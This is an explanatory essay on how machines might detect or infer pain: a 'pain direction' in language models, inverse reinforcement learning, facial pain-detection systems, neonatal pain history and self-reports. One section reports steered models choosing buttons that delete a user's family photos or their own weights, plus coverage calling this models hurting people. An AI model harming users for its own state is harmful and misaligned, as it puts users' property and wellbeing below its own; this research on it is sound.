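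They used "pain" broadly. Their 100 pain sentences covered physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion, so most of them describe what other researchers would call suffering. Another 100 control sentences each shared something with pain. Some were about fear, anger or bad news, some about harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and some were neutral. Every sentence was followed by "I feel:", and the team recorded the activations at that point. They then calculated

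pain direction = average activations for pain sentences − average activations for control sentences,

and removed from the result the main ways in which the control sentences differ among themselves. A sentence's score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

The team did this for 25 models from five families, with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On sentences held back from the calculation, a randomly chosen pain sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen control an estimated 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Small models did about as well as large ones, and models trained only to predict text did about as well as finished assistants. Models evidently learn this distinction from ordinary text, without needing the further training that turns them into assistants.

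The direction might still have been tracking injury rather than pain, so the team tested "numb" sentences, which describe an injury and state that it doesn't hurt. Pain sentences scored between about 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and numb sentences between 0.4 below and 0.3 above. A damage detector would miss this distinction in a wounded soldier who feels nothing. But numb sentences still scored higher than all the other controls in every model, so the separation wasn't clean. Some of the gap between pain and numb sentences may also have arisen because the model had just processed the statement that there was no pain. The gap shrank when the team averaged over the whole sentence.

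How distinct pain is from other bad feelings depends on how one measures it. The similarity of two directions runs from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The team's main method gave pain a similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But that method subtracts the fear and anger sentences when it calculates the pain direction, which lowers the similarity. When the team compared every direction with neutral sentences instead, the figures rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The models represent painful sentences and other unpleasant ones in much the same way, but part of the representation is specific to pain, and that part is consistent from model to model.

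### Whose pain does it track?

A care robot mainly needs to recognise pain in others. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations in which a user mistreated a language model, described their own suffering, or talked about something ordinary. They recorded the model's activations just before it replied. The table gives average scores in standard deviations.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
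| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User mistreats the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model, not to the user's suffering. Of the 21 types of conversation, gaslighting, in which the user tries to make the model doubt itself, scored highest, at +0.85. Conversations with users in physical pain from a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest, at −1.43, below casual chat and factual questions. A care robot that used this direction to detect pain would therefore register less pain when a user had a kidney stone than when a user was making small talk.

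The fear and negative-emotion directions behaved more as one would want. When the user was suffering, both were far higher than in ordinary conversation and somewhat higher than when the user mistreated the model. So the models represent that something is wrong with the user, though this doesn't establish whether they would do anything about it. Threats to shut the model down also raised the fear direction (+0.70) much more than the pain direction (+0.23), which makes sense for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

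The insults and the sufferers' stories differ in more than who is hurt, so the team ran further checks. When they rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), the pain score rose only about half as far above ordinary conversation, which suggests that it depends on both the target and the wording. The team also wrote kind remarks to the model. These averaged −0.03, which is 0.32 above ordinary conversation, compared with 0.78 above it for mistreatment. About 40% of the apparent response to harm might therefore come from something that mistreatment shares with praise, such as being about the model.

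It is also unclear whether the direction tracks harm to the model itself. When the team swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user and the user was about to answer, the scores hardly changed. They also changed little when the team gave the model the part of a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot, although the team couldn't tell how fully the models took on these parts. When the exchange was a scene between two characters in a book, most of the gap between harm and suffering disappeared. These results are consistent with the direction tracking harm to whoever speaks next, but the team doesn't consider them conclusive.

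### What happens when researchers turn it up

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. Tagliabue and colleagues gave the models bland openings, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, and steered them towards pain. As the steering got stronger, the text from all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and most models eventually produced repetition or nonsense. The text hardly ever mentioned a body, even with a version of the direction whose associated words included "burning" and "excruciating".

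The team then fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to stop them from answering that an AI has no feelings, and had them choose between pairs of buttons with stated effects. In one pair, the first button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's photos of their children, while the second would do nothing. The two larger models almost never chose a harmful button without steering, but with steering, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the photo-deleting button 55% of the time.

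In September, news reports presented this as models hurting people to escape pain. The headline of Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) had models harming users "to escape pain-like state", and McRae (2026), in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*, gave the same explanation in the title. The revised paper contradicts it. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the choices do not track relief, and an independent replication reached the same conclusion. Three of their results for the 32-billion-parameter model support this:

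- When relief was free and the other button did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time. The unsteered model chose it 86% of the time.
- The steered model chose to delete the photos more often when the button offered no relief (75%) than when it did (55%).
- The model pressed a harmful button again more often if the first press had not switched off the steering. But this was almost as true when the team steered it in a random direction.

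The steered model also chose to delete its own weights (the numbers that make it up) rather than turn on a desk lamp 88% of the time. This may not have been a preference, because when asked which button was "better" to press and which was "worse", it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply impaired it in general. Steering with a random direction at the same strength usually had much less effect.

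The evidence that models do not seek relief has gaps. In some tests, the model could learn what a button did only by detecting a change in its own state, which it may be unable to do. The result may also be specific to the pain direction. Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. Tagliabue and colleagues cite runs in which a model used a reset tool on 21% to 35% of turns to remove a direction for general negative feeling, compared with 2% to 5% for the pain direction. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable.

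Later coverage was more careful. Lake (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* that the findings do not show that models feel anything. By then someone had used the method to build an online "AI torture chamber", where visitors could talk to small models steered towards the language of pain. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, points out that the paper never claimed the models consciously experience pain.

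### Association, concept, role or state

The most modest interpretation is that the direction reflects which words occur together. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. A pain direction built from embeddings ranked a pain sentence above a control 84% to 88% of the time, so most of the sorting requires very little understanding. Embeddings also ranked the user's physical pain at or near the bottom of the 21 conversation types, which suggests that vocabulary partly explains that odd result.

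But word association can't fully explain these results. The gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models and at most 0.30 in the embeddings. When the team changed pain sentences from "I" to "he" or "she", the average score fell from +0.84 to −0.07 in the language models, but stayed about the same or rose in three of the four sets of embeddings. The language models' scores depended on who was in pain, which can't be determined from a list of neighbouring words.

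The direction may be part of a concept of pain. The best evidence is the numb test, because someone with the concept should be able to tell an injury that hurts from one that doesn't. The direction's associated vocabulary also includes the Dutch, French and German words for pain. But its handling of kidney stones is a serious defect in a general concept of pain, because a kidney stone is about as clear a case of pain as there is. The direction looks more like a concept of hurt, mostly emotional, felt by the person about to speak. To make GPT-4-style judgements of patients' stories, the models must hold information about other people's physical pain in some other form, which nobody in these studies has located.

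Alternatively, steering may make the model play a character who is in pain. Novels, diaries and internet forums contain many people who describe themselves as worthless failures, and a model that has learned to continue such texts could produce similar ones. This explains the steered writing well but the button choices less well, because people in despair don't usually delete a stranger's family photos when they could turn on a lamp instead. Role-play is also compatible with the model having a concept of pain, since an actor needs some concept of pain to portray it.

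The remaining possibility is that the models have a state that works like pain, whether or not they feel it. In its favour, activation along the direction rises when someone mistreats the model, and increasing it disrupts behaviour, as severe pain does in people. Tagliabue and colleagues compare the models, which didn't seek relief, to animals that become passive after electric shocks they can't escape. But those animals became passive only after experiencing the shocks, while the models were passive from the first choice.

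Two further results count against this reading. The team replayed 140 conversations in which users insulted or gaslit the model, without any steering, and the model never chose the purely harmful button in 560 choices. The direction was active in those conversations but did not have the effect that artificial steering had. And when the team removed the direction from the models, 24 of the 25 responded to hostile users much as before. The removal test could have missed effects that don't show up in the models' writing. Still, if neither the direction's natural activity nor its removal changes what a model does, the direction would lack most of the causes and effects by which functionalists define pain.

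On balance, the evidence suggests that language models have a partial concept of pain, mixed with a good deal of word association and perhaps some role-play under steering. This evidence does not show that the models feel pain, and could not rule out that they do.

### Tests still missing

These studies leave out much of the human concept of pain, most obviously the distinction between how intense pain is and how unpleasant it is. The trade-off experiments varied intensity, and the pain direction mixes physical pain with shame and grief, but none of the studies checked whether a model represents intensity and unpleasantness separately. Researchers could test this with stories about lobotomy patients, whose pain was as intense as ever but no longer troubled them, and about people terrified by a mild ache. Finding one direction in a model's activations that tracks intensity and another that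 tracks unpleasantness would be good evidence of a richer concept.

None of these studies gave models the written pain-rating test on which people who have never felt pain did as well as everyone else. The test would be easy to run, although the answers may be in the models' training data. Questions about ratios would be harder to run but more useful. For example, researchers could ask models, and patients who have had both pains, how many hours of a dull ache are as bad as a minute of scraping.

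The numb test covers injury without pain. It needs a counterpart that tests whether a model also recognises pain without injury, as in a burning sensation in a hand that healed two years ago, and pain without any outward sign, as in a paralysed newborn during surgery. The test sentences should avoid words like "hurt" and "agony", so that the model has to work out the pain from the situation.

Finally, researchers could look for a direction that does track a user's physical pain, then turn it up or down. If turning it down made a model recommend scraping the old man's heel without an anaesthetic, and turning it up made the model ask how he was bearing the pain, the model would be using its representation of his pain to decide what to do. The Pain Axis experiments changed a direction that tracks something else, and tested the effects in only one family of models, all much smaller than current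 commercial models.

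## What can a machine learn about pain from behaviour?

A language model could contain a great deal of information about pain in general but not how much the old man's heel hurts this morning. The care robot can learn this partly by watching him, recording which treatment he chooses when it offers him both and whether he winces.

### From choices to values

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring people's goals from what they do, works from choices. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to get as much of it as it can. To work back from a person's actions to the reward, which stands for what they value, the machine needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. The usual one, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, is that people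 tend to choose what they value but sometimes slip:

Pr(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a)).

Here R(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β is how reliably they choose the better option. If β is 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that this assumption tolerates many kinds of error about how people choose, but the stricter assumption that they always choose the best option tolerates none.

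Suppose the man chooses scraping on eight Tuesdays out of ten and the dressing on the other two. With two options, the formula gives

Pr(scraping) / Pr(dressing) = exp(β × (R(scraping) − R(dressing))).

The left side is 4, so β times the difference in value is about 1.4. If β is 1, scraping is worth 1.4 more to him than the dressing, and if β is 0.5, it is worth 2.8 more. The robot can't tell from his choices which β is correct. It also can't tell how bad either treatment is, because adding the same amount to both values leaves the difference unchanged. Values of −1 and −2.4 predict the same choices as −20 and −21.4. The robot would learn more by offering him an anaesthetic and seeing what he would give up for it.

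He may also still be finding out which treatment suits him. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a machine knows only that someone's choices improve with experience, it can learn which option is best for them but not how much better it is than the others. The machine can learn more about someone whose mistakes follow the formula, because such a person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

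### The runner with the injured ankle

A runner hurts her ankle halfway through a race and keeps going. Finishing has a value of 5 to her and stopping has a value of 0. One explanation is that the pain has a value of −2 to her. Another is that its value is −8, but in the excitement she counts only a quarter of it.

| | Pain gets its full weight | Pain gets a quarter of its weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
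| True cost of the pain | 2 | 8 |
| Cost as she weighs it | 2 | 2 |
| Value that drives her choice | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Net outcome for her | 5 − 2 = +3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

If β is 1, she has a 95% chance of continuing to run under either explanation. Watching her run more such races would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same probability every time. But a machine designed to help her should strap up her ankle if the first explanation is right, and try to get her to stop if the second is.

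Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. Any reward can fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour the machine observed.

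Scientists normally get rid of odd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that it doesn't help. These are among the simplest explanations of the runner:

- She values nothing, and this is just how she behaves.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
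- She values doing anything else, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a line or two more. A sensible explanation, in which she cares about both the race and her ankle but neglects pain when she is excited, also has to specify how large her biases are, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer, and call this a conjecture. They prove, however, that reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length. For example, a man who takes painkillers and snatches his hand from the fire could be explained as wanting pain and consistently failing to get it.

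More observation can't solve this, because the proofs hold even if the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Yet people manage to judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which they don't get from observation alone. A machine's makers would have to give it some such assumptions too.

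Experimenting on a person can sometimes reveal a bias that observation alone can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses among options that either work or fail, and who misperceives some of the results. Suppose a cream relieves a man's pain half the time, but he mistakes half of its failures for successes. He will behave exactly like a man who perceives the results correctly and whose cream works 75% of the time, so a machine that sees only their choices can't tell the two men apart.

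Biechy and colleagues show that the machine can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, but a biased person who expects it to succeed discounts the failures and continues. To run this test, the robot would have to secretly replace the cream with something useless and leave the man in pain. The test would also miss a man whose only error is failing to notice relief, because the replacement would give him none.

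### Reading faces

People also show pain in ways they don't usually choose, such as limping, guarding a sore arm or grimacing. Researchers often measure grimaces with the Prkachin and Solomon index, which adds up the strength of four facial signs:

index = lowered brow + raised cheeks or tightened eyelids + wrinkled nose or raised upper lip + closed eyes.

When a sign has two versions, the index counts only the stronger one. *Pain in 3D* (2025) describes the index as strongly correlated with people's reports of pain, but *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.37.

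Automated systems learn to recognise pain from labelled videos, but the labels don't always record pain. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used videos of volunteers receiving electric shocks to the arm and hand. The "low pain" shocks were set at the level where each volunteer began to feel pain, and the "high pain" shocks at the most that volunteer would tolerate. The system sorted videos of 12 new people into no, low and high pain with 56% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among equally common levels. Adjusting the shocks to each person makes the labels a better guide to pain, but they still record the shock level, so a label stayed the same even if the volunteer got used to the shocks and felt less pain.

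Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression*, filmed 63 intensive-care patients and labelled each clip by whether the face looked relaxed, tense or grimacing. Their video system distinguished relaxed faces from tense or grimacing ones about 81% of the time, and from grimacing ones alone about 88% of the time. This is useful for detecting grimaces, but a patient in agony with a relaxed face would be labelled as having no pain, and the system would be scored as correct for giving the same label.

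Patients' own scores are better labels when patients can give them. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) filmed 50 patients five times during their first half hour in the recovery room after surgery. Their system's pain scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the patients' own. But nearly everyone's pain was fading, from an average of 6.1 out of 10 after one minute to 2.8 after thirty. The published averages and spreads imply that giving every patient the average score for that moment, without using the video, would have achieved a correlation of about 0.7.

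The system also recognised only 44% of severe pain cases. Tarkhan and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy across four levels of pain, which doesn't fit their other figures. The system recognised 85% of pain-free cases and at most 72% of cases at any other level, so 78.5% accuracy would require at least half the cases to be pain-free. That is hard to reconcile with the average score of 4.4.

A system can perform much worse outside the setting in which it was developed. Tarkhan and colleagues cite another system whose correlation with pain scores fell from 0.63 on a standard collection of shoulder-pain videos to 0.22 on 931 emergency patients. Chronic pain may be even harder to assess. Bi and colleagues filmed 36 patients at a pain clinic and found a correlation of about −0.07 between the facial index and the patients' scores. Some patients reported high pain with almost neutral faces, while others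 scored high on the index because they were talking. Even after the team removed the eight videos in which facial expression and reported pain differed most, the best system picked the right one of five pain levels only 25.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common level would have been right for 25% of the videos.

### Stoicism, exaggeration and chosen pain

A facial expression is ambiguous in the same way as the runner's choice, because a stoical man in bad pain may look just like an expressive man in mild pain. People also hide pain to reassure a daughter or keep a job, and exaggerate it to win a free kick or because the last doctor ignored them. Doctors' prejudices about whole groups make pain even harder to judge. Bourke's lecture *What Is Pain?* describes texts that called the same people both insensitive to pain and prone to exaggerate it.

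Comparing a person only with themselves avoids some of these prejudices. Tarkhan and colleagues' system records each patient's resting face for about five seconds and measures later expressions against it. But it made these recordings as patients arrived in the recovery room, when many were already in considerable pain, so the resting faces may already have shown some of that pain. The care robot could get a better baseline by watching the man for months and learning which expressions are unusual for him. It would still need other evidence of how much pain goes with each expression.

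People also choose pain. Someone getting a tattoo accepts it for the sake of the result, and a machine can account for this by giving the tattoo a high enough value. It is harder to tell whether the person would rather avoid the pain at all. The machine would learn most by offering the same result without it. Most people would probably accept a cream that numbed the skin perfectly while the tattooist worked. Someone who has ordered a very hot curry would not want the burn removed, because it is part of what they ordered. A woman who refuses an epidural during labour may want to experience the birth fully or may just be afraid of the needle. To distinguish these, the machine would have to offer her pain relief without a needle, and even then her refusal might have another explanation.

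Many of the people who most need a machine to recognise their pain cannot describe it or choose a treatment. Nursing homes already use an app called PainChek for residents with dementia. It scans the face for nine signs of pain, and a carer then checks for 33 others in the resident's voice, movements, behaviour, activity and body. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 of these assessments, covering 89,230 residents. Each sign scores one point, regardless of its intensity. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, a total of 6 or less means no pain, and severe pain starts at 16. A resident who showed all nine facial signs and no others would therefore be rated as having mild pain.

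*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the PainChek app with an older observation scale in 103 American residents. The two tools agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain and in 69% to 83% of cases at the other pain levels. Two of the paper's five authors work for PainChek. The older scale also relies on what an observer can see, so the tools could agree and both miss a resident who is in pain but doesn't show it. The app may still help by making a busy carer stop and look.

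### Operating on infants

Doctors once discounted newborns' behaviour as evidence that they felt pain. According to *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that newborns' reactions to pain were only reflexes. Later scientists added that parts of a newborn's nervous system lack myelin, the fatty coating around many adult nerve fibres, and took this to mean that those parts did not work. Surgeons operated on infants, including Jeffrey Lawson, with little or no anaesthesia into the 1980s. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* describes the "Liverpool technique", in which anaesthetists gave babies muscle relaxants without an adequate painkiller, leaving them unable to struggle.

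*Fetal Pain* reports that many clinicians in the 1980s justified withholding opiates from newborns by citing the drugs' risks, not evidence that newborns felt nothing. This reason and the reflex theory would have supported each other, because it is hard to justify giving a dangerous drug to a patient whose crying is thought to be only a reflex.

The theory closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's simplest explanation of the runner, that she values nothing and this is just how she behaves. More crying could not refute the theory, because it already predicted crying. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, a doctor who starts with a probability of zero that newborns feel pain will end with zero, whatever the baby does.

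In 1987, the physicians Anand and Hickey drew attention to newborns' large physiological stress responses to surgery, and to evidence that adequate anaesthesia reduced complications and deaths. This undermined the medical case for withholding anaesthesia, though it did not strictly prove that newborns feel pain, since a body can produce a stress response without it. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* quotes their conclusion that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to older patients. *New techniques, new challenges* acknowledges that practice took time to change.

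A machine that learned from doctors' choices before 1987 would have inferred that newborns' pain mattered very little. If it had learned from the babies' behaviour instead, its makers would still have had to assume that crying during surgery probably means pain. That assumption was reasonable at the time, because newborns cry and pull away when exposed to things that hurt adults, and wrongly rejecting it would do enormous harm.

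A quiet baby may still be in pain. The neurobiologist Maria Fitzgerald told a pain conference that the field has no agreed way to reliably assess how babies perceive pain (Newswise, *Babies Feel Pain Even if They're Not Crying*). This makes it hard to train machines to recognise pain in newborns. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (2026) used 175 videos of newborns during events such as a heel prick, a puff of air or a move to another crib. Only 49 were labelled "pain", one for each baby, and the babies could not confirm the labels. The test set had 17 videos, and a program that always answered "no pain" would have got 12 of them right.

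### Telling the machine about human bias

One remedy is to give the machine an explicit model of the mistakes people make. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe several attempts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Evans and colleagues modelled people who give too much weight to the near future, Singh and colleagues modelled attitudes to risk, and Chan and colleagues tested a range of biases from psychology. Chan's team found that a wrong model can cause large errors about what people value, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

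The runner shows how good the model has to be. Suppose the machine knows that the race is worth 5 to her and that she acts as if the pain cost 2. If she gives pain a fraction f of its true weight, the true cost is 2/f and the net outcome is

5 − 2/f.

This is +1 if f is 0.5 and −3 if f is 0.25, and it changes sign at 0.4. The machine's advice therefore depends on whether runners in mid-race give pain more or less than 40% of its proper weight. The machine can't learn f from her choice to keep running. It might learn f from choices she makes when calm a week later, if its makers assume that she weighs pain properly then, but by that time she may have forgotten how much it hurt.

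If the man refuses the scraping, the care robot also can't tell from his refusal whether he hates the pain or cares little about walking next month. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that none of the standard methods is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future.

Engineers could also have the machine learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into serious practical difficulties. The machine needs either examples of people whose true values are already known or an assumption that people are nearly rational. For pain, nobody has such examples, and the runner may be far from rational.

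*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes the simpler approach of changing β for particular pieces of human feedback to offset bias. A machine could use a low β for choices people make in the middle of a race. A runner's decision to continue would then be weaker evidence that running was good for her, but it would still be evidence for that as long as β was above 0. To conclude that she was making herself worse off, the machine would need a reason to think she was biased towards continuing.

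### Defining values by feeling

Sotala suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has previously found reward, and which the person has come to value for their own sake. He proposes that machines should look for these concepts rather than for what explains people's choices. The brain stores these values at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. Physical pain is one of the original sources of negative reward, and the bad feeling can spread from it to whatever usually comes before it. After a few painful Tuesdays, the man might feel dread when he hears the robot's wheels in the corridor.

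Sotala's machine would learn someone's values by first finding out what that person experiences as rewarding or unpleasant, then mapping how they feel about different concepts, and using the map to rank possible outcomes. It would also apply the map to its own plans, so a robot could not rewire the man's brain to make him enjoy scraping if the idea would horrify him.

This works better for the runner. The machine would go by how bad her ankle feels, so a pain of 8 would count as 8 even if she ignored it. It would also give the right answer about the infants, who could feel bad even though they made no choices to observe.

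Sotala's proposal focuses on what people like rather than what they want, because compulsions involve wanting without liking, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Feelings can be a poor guide to what is good for someone. A man with a phobia of needles may feel much worse about the anaesthetic injection than about the scraping it would numb, and a machine that followed only his feelings would skip the injection and leave him to suffer. Sotala allows for moral reasoning when a person's intuitions conflict, but accepts that his framework doesn't fully explain inner conflict and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

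Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to any machine that tries to infer affect from behaviour alone. The assumption that feelings are what count is itself normative. It is a good assumption for pain, but the machine still has to find out what the man feels. If it judges from his face, it will again have to guess how much he is hiding, though it could ask him instead.

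## What can a machine learn from people's reports of pain?

The care robot can ask the man with the sore heel how much the scraping hurts. Doctors and researchers mostly do the same. In 1968 the nurse Margo McCaffery wrote that "pain is whatever the experiencing person says it is", a line that Jordan and colleagues quote. This is a sensible working rule because an honest answer to "How much does it hurt?" is about the pain, unlike a jerk of the foot or a fast pulse. It can't be literally true, though, because people sometimes lie about pain and a paralysed newborn can't report it.

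Researchers also use reports to check other measures of pain. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (Zhang, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have language models find severe pain in American veterans' medical notes and to compare the results with a survey in which 3,725 veterans rated their own pain. If reports are wrong in some consistent way, a machine that learns from them will repeat the error and still score well when checked against them.

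### What a number from 0 to 10 measures

People are usually asked to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 0 is no pain, but the meaning of the top of the scale varies. Lee, You and Dildine (2026), in *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, ended their scale at "most intense pain imaginable", while other researchers end theirs at "extreme pain". Someone with a vivid imagination might give the same pain a lower number on the first scale.

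If the man says 3 one Tuesday and 6 the next, the robot can reasonably conclude that the second scraping hurt more. It can't conclude that it hurt twice as much, because nothing ensures that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose the robot can split the work into two sessions that he would rate 5 and 5, or two that he would rate 2 and 8. Which plan is better depends on how badness grows with the rating, r:

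| Badness of a pain rated r | Total for 5 and 5 | Total for 2 and 8 | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| r² | 50 | 68 | 5 and 5 |
| √r | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2 and 8 |

All three rules put the pains in the same order, so the robot can't tell from his ratings which rule is right. It would have to ask him which plan he prefers.

Doctors partly avoid this problem by relating pain scores to how pain affects patients' lives. Zhang and Wilson's team counts 7 or more as severe because earlier research found that this cut-off best explained how much pain interfered with patients' lives. In their survey, the veterans also reported how much pain interfered with their enjoyment of life and general activity. If a man's pain stays at 5 but he can walk to his allotment again, he is better off, but a pain score alone would not show the improvement.

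Comparing people is harder. Suppose each person divides the badness of a pain by the badness of the worst pain they can imagine:

rating = 10 × badness / worst imaginable badness.

If a man's worst imaginable pain has a badness of 50, he will rate a pain of 30 as 6 out of 10. A woman who has had kidney stones might imagine a pain of 100, so she would rate the same pain as 3. If her pain rose to 40, she would rate it as 4, and a robot with one dose of painkiller would give it to the man, although her pain was worse. Averaging over many people removes such differences only if people with high and low maximums are spread evenly across the groups being compared.

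Shared reference points make people's pain a little easier to compare. A robot could ask both patients whether their pain is worse than a visit to the dentist, but some people find the dentist much more painful than others do. To compare their pain, the robot has to make an assumption that no rating can confirm, such as that similar injuries usually feel about equally bad to similar people.

### Whether "pain" means a feeling or a condition of the body

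A report also depends on what the person means by "pain". Most philosophers hold that a pain exists only while someone feels it, and many assume that everyone else agrees. The example of the man with an injured thigh and a perfect painkiller relies on this assumption, since readers are supposed to agree that his pain has gone.

In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) tested a similar case, in which Sally burns her hand at work and takes a painkiller. When a doctor presses the hand, she shrugs and says it doesn't hurt. The next morning the drug has worn off, and she shouts "Ouch!" Reuter and Sytsma asked 67 people whether there was a pain in Sally's injured hand during the first examination, even though she didn't feel it, and 67% said yes. Two rewordings gave 63% and 71%.

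Other stories produced larger majorities. George Orwell wrote that when a sniper shot him in the Spanish Civil War, his broken arm didn't hurt until some time later. Of 47 people who read his account, 83% said there had been a pain that Orwell didn't feel. In a separate story, 90% of a small group of 31 said that an injured patient absorbed in a film still had the pain. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively conclude that most people think of pain as a condition of the body that a person may not notice.

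Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, accept that people often talk about pain this way but deny that this captures the whole concept. They think the ordinary concept has several strands, some bodily and some mental, and that context affects which one comes to the fore. They call such a concept "polyeidic", meaning that it contains many ideas. *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* investigates whether individuals also differ in which strand they favour.

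The many-stranded view seems to fit the results better. About a third of people denied that Sally's hand contained a pain, which is more than we would expect if everyone had a purely bodily concept. Mentioning a pain in her hand also directs attention to the hand, and someone could say yes to the question while still denying that Sally was in pain. In an earlier study that Borg and colleagues describe, people judged whether conjoined twins who stub a shared foot feel one pain or two. On a scale from 1 (clearly the same pain) to 7 (clearly different pains), the average answer was 3.29, fairly close to the midpoint.

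This matters when a doctor or a machine interprets an answer. *Is Pain "All in your Mind"?* notes that scientists and clinicians widely agree that pain is essentially at least partly mental, so a patient who uses "pain" to mean a condition of the body may be answering a different question from the one they meant to ask. Reuter told UZH News, the University of Zurich's news site, that it is often unclear what we mean when we talk about pain. If the robot numbs the man's heel and asks "Is there still pain in your heel?", he might say yes because the sore is still there, and the robot might then give him an anaesthetic he doesn't need. "How bad does it feel right now?" is a better question, but a machine that learns from old medical records can't reword the questions.

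### Felt pain and remembered pain

People often rate pain after it has ended, so their reports depend on memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a second trial, the students held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then for 30 seconds more while it warmed by about one degree, which was still uncomfortable but less so. Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer trial.

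The students' reports of discomfort during the trials, which they made by adjusting a row of lights, help explain why. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11 split almost evenly between the two trials. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing.

Psychologists describe this pattern with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience roughly by averaging its worst and last moments, and its length hardly matters. Redelmeier and Kahneman had found the pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later judged them to be.

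Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003) then tested whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or one in which the doctor kept the tip of the camera motionless in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The doctor opened the envelope containing the assignment only near the end, so it couldn't affect the earlier stages. Patients rated their pain every minute by moving a marker on a screen, and rated their total discomfort once the drugs had worn off.

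| | Normal ending | Longer ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the gentler ending rated the procedure half a point better in memory. The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance, although it became statistically significant after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, reason for the procedure and the doctor's findings.

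The trial doesn't show that patients preferred more pain. Total pain, measured as average pain multiplied by length, was about 99 for the normal procedure and 97 for the longer one, because the extra time was short and the two groups differed slightly in other ways. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will choose more pain, because each student went through both versions.

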